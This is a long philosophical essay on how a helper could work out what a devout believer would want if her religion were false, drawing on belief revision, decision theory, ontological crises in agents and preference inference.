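Paul expected to lose more. In 1 Corinthians 15, he told the Corinthians that if the dead don't rise, their faith is futile and they may as well eat and drink, for tomorrow they die. But he was supposing that there is no resurrection while still assuming that God exists. He also asks what he gained by fighting wild beasts at Ephesus if the dead don't rise, which is a question about sacrifices that make sense only if something comes afterwards. It bears directly on Ruth's refusal of treatment, and much less on taking soup to a sick neighbour, which helps the neighbour whether or not there is an afterlife.

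John Locke went further in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), where he argued that the state should tolerate most religious differences but not atheism. He said promises and oaths can have no hold on an atheist: "The taking away of God, though but even in thought, dissolves all." If Locke is right, Ruth has a good reason not to entertain the helper's question.

Locke's and Grotius's claims about promises are compatible, because Grotius was discussing which rules would bind people and Locke was discussing what makes people keep their word. Promises could still bind in a godless world even if everybody broke them. Locke's claim is hard to believe about all atheists, because so many of them keep their promises, but it could be true of a particular believer who has only ever kept hers out of fear of God. The helper therefore can't settle Ruth's case by deciding which philosopher was right,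 though experiments on whether believers' moral judgements depend on God's commands give some idea of what to expect.

### The fear of losing God's threat

Some believers say that without the fear of hell, nothing would stop people from murdering one another. Yudkowsky argues in *Fake Morality* that anyone who worries about this already has a reason not to murder. He imagines that a powerful being called Omega threatens to kill you if you enter a bathroom between 7 and 10 in the morning. If Omega withdrew the threat, you would be relieved, not terrified that nothing would keep you out of the bathroom. A believer who is horrified that God might no longer punish murder must therefore have something against murder besides the punishment.

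He adds that nobody makes the same argument about pork. If divine punishment were people's only guide, unpunished pork-eating should alarm them as much as unpunished murder. He tells religious readers that if they ever lose their faith, they can avoid whatever they were afraid God might not punish.

A believer could object that she is only afraid of being murdered. That fear would be self-interested and wouldn't show that she objects to committing murder. The helper can address this by asking how she would feel about being free to kill someone herself.

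A better reply is that Yudkowsky's example removes the wrong thing, since God stops punishing murder but still exists and presumably still disapproves of it. Ruth may think murder is wrong because God made people and loves them, not because he punishes it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Which values are stable under ontology* similarly argues that, for believers, God's existence is supposed to make certain things good, so the value of those things depends on God in a way that the value of a cake doesn't.

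On this view, Ruth is horrified as someone who still believes that God makes murder wrong, so we can't infer from her horror how she would feel if she didn't believe this. Similarly, a chess player might be appalled by a proposal to let rooks move diagonally, but he might not object to sliding a rook-shaped piece of wood diagonally across a table if chess didn't exist.

I think this reply shows that the fear doesn't prove her aversion would survive, but the fear is still evidence that it would. The chess player has no feelings about rooks outside chess, whereas Ruth didn't need to think about God before getting upset that a neighbour's child was hurt. Believers sometimes explain this by saying that God wrote the moral law in people's hearts. That may be so, but then the aversion is already in Ruth's heart. If we suppose that there is no God, it is still there and came from somewhere else.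 Whether she would still endorse it is a separate question.

### When a value refers to nothing

An agent uses an ontology, a model of what exists, to predict and judge the results of its actions, and its goals may be stated in terms of that model. If the agent replaces the model, its old goals may no longer be well defined. Peter de Blanc calls this general problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), and notes that humans have such crises too.

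His proposed solution is to translate each state of the new model back into the old one. If U gives the value of each old state t, and φ(t | s) is the probability with which the new state s counts as t, then the value of s is:

U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

De Blanc chooses the translation that lets each model predict the other's behaviour and sensory data as closely as possible. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions but then discovers has five. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, and the middle position counted as roughly half of each of the two old middle positions. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

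That worked because both corridors have a right-hand end. In a godless world, nothing corresponds to God, but the method still has to match every new state with some old state. Suppose Ruth feels a presence while she prays one evening. Both models predict the same feeling, so the translation could match that evening with one in the old model when God was there, and give it the same value. Ruth would object that she wanted God's company and not just the feeling of it. De Blanc has some sympathy with this kind of objection, since he rejects goals defined entirely by an agent's perceptions. He also calls his method ad hoc.

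Philosophers and LessWrong's readers disagree about how serious the crisis would be for a believer. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith as a clear example, but Wei Dai doubts that it is one. He imagines a robot that collects loose change and crashes when a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, because its goals are defined in terms of coins and the new model has none. By comparison, a believer who loses her faith changes her model very little. She still thinks the world contains herself, other people and matter, but no longer thinks it contains gods.

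A commenter replied that discovering that something isn't real is harder than discovering that it isn't fundamental. Apples still exist after we learn that they are made of atoms. Wei Dai may be right that the believer's model changes less than the robot's, but the size of the crisis also depends on how many of the believer's values refer to the thing that turned out not to be real, and most of Ruth's do.

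### Re-carving, breakdown or a different agent

In the discussion of *Which values are stable under ontology*, Thane Ruthenis argues that a theist's real values wouldn't change if she learned that God does not exist. He compares her to a boy who looks forward all day to a cake and finds that his mother was too busy to bake it. The boy still likes cake, but there is less of it in the world than he thought. Similarly, in his view, the theist would revise her picture of the world to leave God out and look for other things to value. If she found none, she would give the world a value of zero and break down.

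His opponents think that this makes the separation too easy. One says that a theist's concept of a world already includes God, so she can't remove God from it and value what remains. This opponent concludes that a believer who loses her faith may be the same person afterwards but is a different agent, one her earlier self wouldn't accept as a legitimate heir. Ruthenis answers that a religion may teach its followers to expect losing their faith to be a kind of death because that expectation keeps them from leaving, and that some who do leave deny that this happened to them.

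In *Religious Conversion and Loss of Faith*, Le Poidevin (2021) asks whether these two changes resemble what Thomas Kuhn called paradigm shifts in science, after which people can hardly compare the old view with the new one. In three philosophers' accounts of their own changes of outlook, he finds this difficulty in the move away from atheism or humanism, but not necessarily in the loss of faith. Three philosophers are a tiny and unusual sample, but if the pattern is general, the "different agent" objection is weaker for Ruth than for the atheist who tries to imagine what he would want if her religion were true.

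Breaking down and re-carving can also happen one after the other. A commenter on Wei Dai's post describes being depressed for about two weeks after he stopped believing that the universe had a meaning. He then decided that he cared about things because he was built that way, and he says he now loves life. If a helper had asked him during the first week what he wanted, his answer would have been very different from the one he would give now.

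Re-carving may not have a single right result either. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) imagines two people who both object to coercion and then come to think of the mind as a collection of parts that put pressure on one another. One decides that only coercing other people is wrong. The other also stops using guilt to force herself to do things. They reach different conclusions even though they began with nearly the same value and learned the same thing. Similarly, Ruth and her sister might both value "serving God", but without God, Ruth might end up serving the poor and her sister tending the shrine.

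The helper can avoid part of this dispute. LessWrong's entry on extrapolated volition says that taking a pill that made you want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, because you would merely have begun to want something else. A crisis of faith might change Ruth in the same way, so the helper shouldn't simply predict what she would ask for after one. The helper should instead apply the concerns she has now to a world without God, and leave a gap where they give no answer.

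### Wanting the practice without the belief

A person who stops believing in a religion need not give up all of its activities. Religious fictionalists hold that religious claims are meant to describe reality, but that a person can take part in a religion without believing them. In *Religion For Naturalists*, Deng asks how far someone who thinks nothing supernatural exists could go in living a believer's life.

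She rejects the idea that such a person could treat the claims as true in all everyday situations and disbelieve them only when thinking critically. Suppose he accepts in this way that God forbids him to remarry. He can't base his decision on a command he thinks nobody gave, so he has to rely on what he believes about marriage apart from the story. The story can help him explore those beliefs, but it can't give him an independent reason.

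According to Deng, make-believe remains possible. She borrows the philosopher Richard Joyce's example of a Sherlock Holmes fan who spends a day following the detective's routes through London, knowing that Holmes never existed. A person can attend services in the same spirit and be moved by them. Deng admits that much of the comfort is lost, because however absorbing the story is, it still matters whether one will really see the dead again.

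Leng's *Is the Pope Catholic?* lists more ordinary attractions, including company, church music, the discipline of regular prayer, a place at a good church school, and tea and cakes after mass. It also discusses Christopher Jay's argument, drawn from Kant, that believing in heavenly rewards is morally dangerous because people may start doing good for the sake of the reward. Expecting a reward also makes wishes harder to sort, because as long as Ruth expects one for visiting her neighbours, even she may find it hard to tell how much she cares about them.

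Leng cites behavior around grief and death to suggest that many self-described believers may already be immersed in make-believe. If so, some of their wishes already do not depend on the belief. But grief is weak evidence of this, because people also cry at airports when they part from someone they fully expect to see again.

Fictionalism shows how to separate two of Ruth's wishes. If there is no God, she might still want to pay for a congregation whose services she loves, but a make-believe command would give her no reason to refuse the treatment. Her wish for her children to stay in the faith has at least three parts. She wants them to be saved, to believe what is true and to share her way of life. Without God, there is no salvation, and the wish for them to believe what is true counts against teaching them the creed. The wish to share festivals and songs with them may be as strong as ever.

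The table sorts all six wishes, assuming there is no God and death is the end. The entries are what a helper might reasonably guess before checking them against Ruth's own answers.

| Ruth's wish | Why she has it | Does it depend on the religion? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the treatment | As a means of obeying God and perhaps of reaching heaven | Yes | Any separate reason, such as a dread of hospitals |
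| Give a tenth of her income | Partly to obey God, partly to support the congregation's work | Partly | A wish to give, perhaps a different amount or to someone else |
| Praise God for ever | For its own sake, but its object would not exist | Yes | Related wishes, such as singing with others or thanking her parents |
| Keep her children in the faith | For their salvation, for the truth and for a shared way of life | Partly | Shared customs, with her wish for them to believe the truth now opposed to teaching the creed |
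| Care for her sick neighbours | Mostly for their sake, partly because God commands it | Mostly not | The care itself, perhaps with fewer visits |
| Do what God wants | For its own sake, whatever God's will turns out to be | Yes | Nothing that helps her choose, though she may want some of the same things for other reasons |

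## Working out preferences under the supposition, with numbers

A table of Ruth's choice about the treatment separates what she believes from what she values. The numbers are made-up utilities, which measure how much she wants each result. Only their relative sizes matter.

| | Her religion is true | Her religion is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the treatment | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse the treatment | 100 | 0 |

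The 10 stands for the extra decades with her children, which the treatment gives her whether or not her faith is true. The 100 stands for having obeyed God and whatever follows from that after death.

To compare the options, we multiply each utility by Ruth's credence that she would get it, and add up the results. With a credence of 0.98 in her religion:

Refuse: 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 0 = 98

Accept: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 10 = 10

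Refusing is the sensible choice for her. But if we suppose her religion is false, only the right-hand column counts, and there accepting scores 10 and refusing scores 0.

Her credence does not affect that second comparison. She would refuse the treatment if her credence were above 0.1 and accept it if her credence were below 0.1, but at any credence she would want the treatment if her religion were false. If the reward for obedience were infinite, she would refuse at any credence above zero, but accepting would still be better in the right-hand column.

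So a doctor who sees Ruth refuse shouldn't conclude that she doesn't much want to live. Another patient might make the same choice because she is tired of life, but in the right-hand column of her table, refusal would still rank higher.

Supposing that the religion is false is also different from doubting it. A helper might have a credence of 0.2 in Ruth's religion. With that credence and Ruth's utilities, refusing the treatment has an expected utility of 20 and accepting it has an expected utility of 10. Refusing is therefore still better by Ruth's values, even though the helper thinks her religion is probably false and knows she would want the treatment if it were.

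### When Ruth is completely certain

If Ruth's credence is exactly 1, refusing scores 100 and accepting scores 10. The right-hand column still has values, but we can no longer infer them from her choices.

The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's credences and utilities from her preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, sets out Savage's definition of preferring one act to another given an event. We make the two acts' consequences the same outside the event and see whether the person still prefers one. For Ruth, we compare refusing with a plan to refuse if her religion is true and accept if it is false. These differ only if her religion is false.

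With a credence of 0.98 in her religion, the mixed plan scores 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 10 = 98.2, and refusing scores 98. She prefers the mixed plan, so she prefers accepting given that her religion is false. With a credence of 1, both score 100 and she is indifferent. A plan under which someone tortures her if her religion is false also scores 100, so she would be indifferent between that plan and the other two. Savage calls an event null when a person is indifferent between all acts given that event.

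Ruth could still mind the torture. She is indifferent between plans today because she is sure the difference between them will never matter. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi 2020) describes the same difficulty in game theory, where theorists assume that players will respond sensibly to an event the players had thought impossible, although no earlier choice can reveal how they would respond.

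Certainty also causes a problem with probabilities. The usual formula for the probability of B given A is:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The treatment table has only one entry per option for the case in which Ruth's religion is false, but the 10 for accepting could be an average that depends on probabilities. Suppose the treatment is worth 13 if it works and −2 if it fails, and it has a 0.8 chance of working. Its value is then 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × (−2) = 10. This calculation needs the probability that the treatment works given that Ruth's religion is false, and the formula for that probability gives 0/0. Her overall credence of 0.8 that the treatment works doesn't help, because all of that credence belongs to cases in which her religion is true. Steele and Stefánsson restrict the ordinary rule to claims with a credence above zero, and leave open what a person should do on learning something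 to which she had given no credence.

A credence of exactly 1 is extreme, and the formula works again at 0.999999. But the mixed plan then beats refusing by only 0.00001, so in practice her choices would reveal little more than when she was certain.

### Two ways to repair the formula

The first repair is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. Popper functions do this. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) explains that theorists introduced them to define probabilities conditional on events with probability zero. An ordinary probability is then a probability conditional on something that has to be true.

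Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives the main conditions. Any event has probability 1 given itself, and the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up. There is also a product rule. If V is a special case of X, and X is a special case of U, then:

P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U)

Let U be every possibility, X be "Ruth's religion is false", and V be "her religion is false and the treatment works". If Ruth is certain of her religion, P(V | U) and P(X | U) are both zero, so the rule reduces to 0 = P(V | X) × 0, which holds whether P(V | X) is 0.8 or 0.3. A Popper function therefore allows Ruth to have an opinion about what the world would be like if her religion were false, but the rules don't determine what that opinion is.

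The second repair is to give her a list of probability distributions in order of importance, which Halpern calls a lexicographic probability system. He suggests thinking of someone with a main hypothesis and a series of fallbacks. If she sees something that her main hypothesis ruled out, she discards it and uses the next one. Ruth's first distribution puts all its probability on her religion being true, and her second puts it all on there being no God. Each option now gets two scores:

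- refusing scores 100, then 0;
- accepting scores 10, then 10;
- the mixed plan scores 100, then 10.

We compare the first scores and look at the second only to break a tie. Ruth still refuses, since 100 is more than 10, but she is no longer indifferent between refusing and the mixed plan. If we suppose that her religion is false, we ignore the first distribution, and accepting scores higher than refusing, 10 to 0.

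The order of the fallbacks can matter. Siniscalchi imagines that Apple is certain no competitor will develop a foldable phone. The company has beliefs about what would follow if Samsung or Huawei did, but these don't settle which of the two surprises is less implausible. Ruth could have the same gap. She may know what she would expect if there were no God, or if a rival religion that also forbids the treatment were true, but have no view about which is less implausible. Under the supposition that her religion is false, she would want the treatment if "no God" is her first fallback, but refuse it if the rival religion comes first.

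Siniscalchi's answer is to rank one option above another only if every order that fits the person's beliefs gives that ranking. Under this rule, Ruth has no preference about the treatment when she supposes only that her religion is false, but she has one once the helper specifies which of the four readings of "false" to use.

### Finding the missing numbers

Neither repair supplies the values, so the helper needs evidence about Ruth. Economists sometimes find out what people believe by offering them bets, but nobody can settle a bet that applies only in a situation that never arises. In *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Siniscalchi (2022) avoids this problem for games by having every player first report the strategy they plan to follow, with a bonus for sticking to it. The experimenter then uses these reports to settle bets on what players would have done. The method works only if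 players treat every situation as possible, however unlikely, because someone who dismisses a situation as impossible has no reason to answer carefully about it.

We can't copy this exactly, because nobody can report in advance what a godless world would be like. But the helper could invite Ruth to write and sign an instruction to the hospital that would apply only if she lost her faith before the operation. If she is certain this will never happen, she loses nothing by signing. If she takes the possibility seriously, what she writes is evidence of what she would want if her religion were false. This evidence is imperfect because she might lose her faith even if it were true.

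We may learn more from religions that Ruth already thinks false. Suppose one of them also forbids the treatment. We can ask her whether she thinks its leaders are lying or honestly mistaken, and whether she would hope that a member who fell ill accepted the treatment. She can answer as a believer, and her answers suggest what she would expect of her own leaders, and want for herself, if she were in that member's position. The comparison fails where she knows something special about her own congregation, for example that its treasurer once returned a large gift he had received by mistake.

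### Two ways of supposing, and the tithe

Ruth's tithe is a harder case because its value depends on whether her leaders are sincere. Suppose the gift is worth +5 to her if they are, because they spend the money on the sick, and −10 if they are deceivers who keep it. Not giving is worth 0.

Ruth's credence that her religion's leaders are deceivers is 0.05. She thinks a true religion could have dishonest leaders, but that if hers is false, the most likely explanation is that its leaders have been lying about it. The table divides her credence among four possibilities and shows how it changes under two methods of supposing that the religion is false.

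| Possibility | Credence now | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| True religion, sincere leaders | 0.946 | 0 | 0 |
| True religion, deceiving leaders | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| False religion, sincere leaders | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| False religion, deceiving leaders | 0.016 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

Conditioning keeps only the possibilities in which the religion is false and rescales them to add up to 1. Here they add up to 0.02, so we divide 0.004 and 0.016 by that, and deception rises to 0.8. The gift is then worth:

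0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7

Imaging throws no credence away. It moves the credence of each possibility to the most similar one in which the religion is false. If we count a possibility as most similar when the leaders' character stays the same, the 0.946 moves to "false religion, sincere leaders" and the 0.034 moves to "false religion, deceiving leaders". Deception stays at 0.05, and the gift is worth:

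0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × (−10) = 4.25

So Ruth would keep her money under the first method and give it under the second. In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021) match conditioning with the indicative mood ("If her religion is false, what are her leaders like?") and imaging with the subjunctive ("If her religion had been false, what would her leaders have been like?"). They also interpret their results as support for the view that conditioning is the numerical counterpart of revision in AGM, the theory of belief change we used to work out which beliefs Ruth has to give up.

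A helper deciding what to do with Ruth's money should use conditioning. If her religion is false, that is evidence about the people who teach it to her, and it would be odd to ignore it when deciding whether to give them a tenth of her income. Imaging suits a different question. Ruth's brother, who isn't religious, may want to know how much good the congregation does apart from its doctrines. He is asking why the same people would be worth supporting if God had never spoken to the founders, so he should hold their honesty fixed.

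Imaging also relies on a judgement about which possibilities are most similar. Someone might think that the smallest change that would make the religion false is for its leaders to have invented part of it. They would then move much of the 0.946 to "false religion, deceiving leaders", and could get an answer close to that of conditioning. If the leaders' dishonesty would have been a cause of the religion's falsity, then in conditioning we reason back from the effect to its cause, while in imaging, as we used it, we change the effect and leave the cause alone. Gebharter (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, argues that a single causal account can justify the standard rules for both kinds of supposition.

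The two methods can also be combined. Suppose honest leaders attract more gifts, so that Ruth's giving is slight evidence that her leaders are honest. Conditioning on her giving would make the gift look better than it is, because her cheque can't make anyone honest. Causal decision theorists would therefore condition on the religion being false but use something like imaging to suppose that she gives. Evidential decision theorists would condition on both the religion being false and her giving.

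Imaging still works when Ruth's credence in her religion is exactly 1, because it moves all her credence to cases where the religion is false and so avoids dividing by zero. But imaging answers her brother's question, so a helper who switched to it because conditioning was undefined, and reported that Ruth would want to tithe, would not have answered their own. That still requires her probability of deception given that the religion is false, which might be estimated from what she says about the sect across the river.

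The result depends on the probability of deception. The gift breaks even when that probability is one third, since 2/3 × 5 = 1/3 × 10. If Ruth thought that most false religions had honest leaders, she might put it at 0.2. The gift would then be worth 2, and she would want to keep giving.

### How the religion came to be false

We get the figure of 0.8 by assuming that we know only that Ruth's religion is false, with no hint of why. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that ordinary conditioning gives wrong results when we have such hints. His paper is about learning a claim rather than supposing one, but his examples show what a supposition has to specify.

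Al and Betty each toss a coin, and we learn for certain that at least one landed heads. The probability that both did depends on how we learn this. If someone behind a curtain holds up a sign saying only that at least one coin landed heads, three possibilities are equally likely, so the probability is 1/3. If we instead see one coin land heads but can't tell whose it is, and the curtain closes while the other is still in the air, the probability is 1/2. If we twice glimpse a coin showing heads, and think it may have been a different coin each time, the probability can be higher still.

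Yablo calls the facts that could make a claim true its truthmakers. Here they are Al getting heads and Betty getting heads. Under his rule, active conditioning, we take each thing we might have been shown and work out how likely the hypothesis is given that we were shown it. We then average the results, weighting each by how likely it is that we were shown that thing.

Ruth's religion could be false because her leaders made it up or because they honestly passed on a mistake. (We ignore the possibility of both.) Suppose a scholar discovers that the central promise in her scripture rests on a mistranslated word, which makes the probability of an honest mistake 0.9. The gift is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5, so she would want to give. Suppose instead that a newspaper prints letters in which the leaders laugh at their followers for believing them, which makes the probability of deception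 0.99. The gift is then worth 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (−10) = −9.85. In both cases she has learned that her religion is false, but neither value is the −7 we got by conditioning on its falsity alone.

A traditional Bayesian would reply that Ruth has learned that there is a mistranslated word or a bundle of letters, as well as that her religion is false, and that the ordinary rule gives the right answer if we condition on all of this. Yablo considers this reply but doubts that people could describe their full evidence in enough detail, or know beforehand what it would make probable. The helper needn't settle the dispute, because both sides agree that how Ruth finds out can affect what she should think of her leaders.

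When the helper only asks Ruth to suppose that her religion is false, with no scholar or newspaper involved, the case is most like the sign behind the curtain, for which Yablo accepts the ordinary rule. But Ruth can also take hints from the wording of the question. In another of Yablo's examples, a doctor tells you that your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken. This is logically the same as saying that it is sprained, but the probability that it is broken might reasonably rise from 0.5 to 0.75, because a break may be what the doctor noticed. In the same way, if a helper asks Ruth to suppose that her religion is "false, or false and a swindle", she will probably imagine swindlers and keep her money.

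### When values change with beliefs

The treatment table gives the extra decades a value of 10 in both columns, which may be wrong. Ruth might value them at 30 if death is the end, or at 0 if she feels nothing is worth much without God. Economists call a utility state-dependent when the value of a result depends on which state of the world is actual.

Some values depend on what Ruth believes, not on what is true. If she accepts the treatment while still a believer, she may spend those decades convinced that she has defied God. Suppose her guilt lowers the value of accepting by 12. Accepting then scores 10 − 12 = −2, which is worse than refusing, even if her religion is false. The table's 10 is right only if she accepts without that guilt. The right-hand column therefore has to specify both whether her religion is false in the imagined world and what she believes there.

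Savage's third axiom rules out some of this state-dependence by requiring a person to rank results in the same order given any event that isn't null. This is harmless for ordinary bets, since somebody who prefers £20 to £10 will prefer it whether or not it rains. It is much less plausible for the bet "Ruth wins £20 if there is no God", because she might then see no point in the money.

MIT's lecture notes *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* contain a related assumption, that the choice of prizes doesn't affect the probability we infer for an event. We infer a person's probability by offering her prizes that depend on the event and seeing which lottery she finds equally good. If the answer changed with the prizes, this method wouldn't give a single number.

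Even if Ruth's choices pass both tests, they fit more than one combination of beliefs and values. We can cut her credence in her religion from 0.98 to 0.5, multiply every utility in the left-hand column by 1.96, and multiply every utility in the right-hand column by 0.04:

| | Her religion is true | Her religion is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the treatment | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| Refuse the treatment | 196 | 0 |

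With a credence of 0.5, refusing still scores 98 and accepting still scores 10. Every other act also keeps its old score, because the changes in credence and utility cancel. So we can't tell from a woman's choices whether she is a nearly certain believer or is completely undecided but cares very little about what happens in a godless world.

Accepting still beats refusing in the right-hand column, which is enough to tell us what she would want if her religion were false. But the ambiguity matters if the helper replaces her credence with another. If the helper's credence is 0.05, the original table favors accepting, by 10 to 5, while the new table favors refusing, by 9.8 to 1.36.

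It also matters whether the right-hand column is all zeros. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.02 that there is no God, and thinks that nothing would matter in that case. She is then indifferent between all acts given that her religion is false, just as she would be if she were certain that it was true. Savage's method would therefore give her a credence of zero instead of 0.02. Her preferences don't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to ask her which one she is in.

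### When even the order is in doubt

So far we have assumed that Ruth chooses whatever she thinks will best get her what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It divides a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. It then proves that any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour whatever she wants.

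So Ruth's refusal is compatible with all of these descriptions:

- She wants to obey God, and she chooses sensibly.
- She wants to disobey God, and she always chooses what serves her wishes worst.
- She wants nothing, and she refuses out of habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, whatever that happens to be.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest description may not help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description, and by that measure the second description is about as simple as the first, because we only have to reverse both her wants and her way of pursuing them. The last two may be even simpler, because they need little beyond a list of what she does. The sensible description also has to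 include her particular biases, and human biases are complicated. They argue this last point informally and don't prove it, and the whole argument about simplicity assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

For Ruth, this is worse than the ambiguity between credence and utility, which never changed the order of the options in the right-hand column. Reversing her wants reverses that order, so she would refuse the treatment if her religion were false.

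Nobody seriously believes the reversed description. Armstrong and Mindermann think people understand one another because they share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing reasonably. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Asking Ruth doesn't remove the need for them, because talking is also behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse person would say the opposite of what she wanted. The helper has to assume that Ruth usually means what she says and usually acts to get what she wants. That is easy to accept when she says she wants to see her children grow up. It is a bigger assumption when she says how much those years would be worth to her without God, because she has never had to make a choice that depended on the answer.

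## Telling the believer and modelling the believer

To find out what Ruth would want if her religion were false, a helper could tell her that it is and see what she asks for. But her answer would depend on much besides her wishes, such as whether she trusts the helper. There are other ways to proceed, and people easily confuse them because "what she would want if she knew" could describe nearly all of them. A helper can do four things:

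1. Telling: the helper tells Ruth that her religion is false and watches what she does.
2. Predicting: the helper says nothing to Ruth and works out what she would do if someone told her.
3. Inserting: the helper builds a model of Ruth, on a computer or just in the imagination, changes its belief and sees what it wants.
4. Evaluating: the helper leaves Ruth's mind as it is and asks which results her present wishes favour, supposing that the religion is false.

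Telling and predicting are both about Ruth's reaction to news. Telling gives a single reaction, which the helper can't repeat because Ruth can hear the news for the first time only once. Predicting gives a range of possible reactions with probabilities. Inserting measures what she would want after a change of mind, regardless of whether she would believe the news. Evaluating measures the wishes she has today, as we did with the treatment table.

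Only telling requires anybody to assert that the religion is false. Ruth's own minister could do the other three with a clear conscience.

### One woman, different answers

Suppose that Ruth would believe the news with probability 0.1. If she didn't believe it, she would refuse the treatment, as she does now. If she did, there is a 0.8 chance that she would ask for the treatment, and a 0.2 chance that she would be too unhappy to want it. The chance that she asks for it after hearing the news is then:

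0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

| What the helper does | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | One answer, with a 92% chance that it is a refusal | Her reaction to the news |
| Predicting | Refusal 92%, acceptance 8% | The same reaction, estimated in advance |
| Inserting | The model wants the treatment with probability 0.8 | What she would want after losing her faith, including the effects of her mood |
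| Evaluating | Accepting with a clear conscience beats refusing, 10 to 0 | Her present wishes, applied to a world without God |

So two helpers can both be right when one says that Ruth would almost certainly refuse the treatment even if someone told her that her religion was false, and the other says that she would want it if her religion were false.

The helper also learns very little about Ruth's wishes from her reaction. Naomi belongs to the same congregation and has the same illness, but she is so afraid of hospitals that she would refuse the treatment whatever she believed about God. If the helper told both women that their religion was false, Naomi would certainly refuse and Ruth very probably would too, even though, if it is false, Ruth wants the treatment and Naomi doesn't. If Ruth instead heard the news from a minister who had lost his own faith, she might believe it with probability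 0.5. The chance that she asks for the treatment would then rise from 0.08 to 0.4, although her wishes wouldn't have changed.

Inserting is supposed to start from Ruth as she is, so it differs from predicting what she would do in the one case in ten where she believes the news. She is most likely to believe it if she already has private doubts or has quarrelled with her congregation, and in that case she may care less about the congregation than we thought.

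The model also needs to include how the believer came to the new belief. If the helper changes only the belief, the modelled believer is suddenly sure that there is no God, has no idea why, and might reasonably conclude that they are ill. If the helper adds a memory of good evidence, the choice of evidence affects the result, as it did when we compared a mistranslated word with the leaders' mocking letters.

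Ruth can dismiss the news without being stubborn. Her credence in her religion is 0.98, so she thinks it 49 times as likely to be true as false. With the utilities in the treatment table, she accepts the treatment only if her credence falls below 0.1, where she would think the religion more than nine times as likely to be false as true. To move her that far, the news would have to be more than 49 × 9 = 441 times as likely to reach her if the religion were false as if it were true. A doctor who thinks all religions are false would give her the same news either way, so his opinion should hardly move her, just as a missionary's should hardly move an atheist.

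Half-convincing her wouldn't be enough, because at a credence of 0.5 refusing still scores 50 and accepting scores 10. If a helper told her that her religion was false and saw that she was badly shaken but still refused, the helper might conclude that she would refuse even without her faith. But her faith would still be the reason she was refusing.

### "If it is false" and "if I learned that it was false"

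In Fred's case, it doesn't matter whether we ask what he wants if the diamond is in box B or what he would want if he learned that it was. The two questions usually have the same answer, but not always. Suppose your painkillers are sugar pills that work only because you think they are real. If they are sugar, you want to go on taking them and never find out, but if you learned that they were sugar, you would want different pills.

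Conditionals associated with the logician Richmond Thomason make the difference especially clear. *Ramsey + Moore = God* (Chalmers and Hájek, 2007) gives the example "If my business partner is cheating on me, I will never know it." This is sensible to say about a clever partner. But if you imagine learning that he is cheating, you imagine knowing it, and the second half of the sentence becomes false. Ruth could similarly say, and probably be right, "If there is no God and death is the end, I shall never know it."

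Chalmers and Hájek raise a closely related problem for the usual version of the Ramsey test, which we discussed under belief revision. The test comes from Ramsey's remark that two people arguing about "if p, will q?" are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge".

This version of the test makes "If p, then I believe p" acceptable whatever p is. A rational person who accepts p and considers whether she believes it will accept that she does. Otherwise she would be saying something like "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining", the kind of absurdity the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out. A person who accepts every sentence of the form "If p, then I believe p" should think that she is omniscient. By a parallel argument about "If I believe p, then p", she should also think that she is infallible. The paper's title refers to this result, that Ramsey's test and Moore's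 point together commit a rational person to thinking she has the mental powers of a god.

The sentence "If there is no God, I believe that there is no God" passes the test for Ruth. But it is plainly wrong, because if there is no God, she is a devout woman who is mistaken.

Ramsey gives the solution in his next sentence, where he says that the two people are fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. Chalmers and Hájek note that the problem disappears if "if p, then q" is acceptable when the conditional probability of q given p is high. The probability that Ruth disbelieves in God, given that there is no God, is close to zero, so the conditional is unacceptable, as it should be. Evaluating resembles this version, while inserting resembles the one that causes trouble, because it means asking what Ruth would want once she accepted p. In theories of a person's good, philosophers call a related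 mistake the conditional fallacy.

Evaluating can also account for the guilt Ruth would feel if she accepted the treatment while still a believer, because it treats her beliefs as a fact about each result. A helper who says that accepting wins by 10 to 0 has left out that guilt. The score is a fair answer to whether the treatment itself would serve her wishes, but it doesn't describe what would happen if she had the treatment tomorrow.

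### When believers hear bad news

In 1975, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson published an experiment on 50 schoolgirls active in the youth programme of a Presbyterian church in New Jersey. He invented strong evidence that Jesus was not divine and presented it to them. A 2012 blog post on animal research, *Rational processing or rationalization?*, takes its title from Batson's paper and quotes its conclusion. According to the post, the evidence affected the girls with the strongest belief least, and even strengthened their belief.

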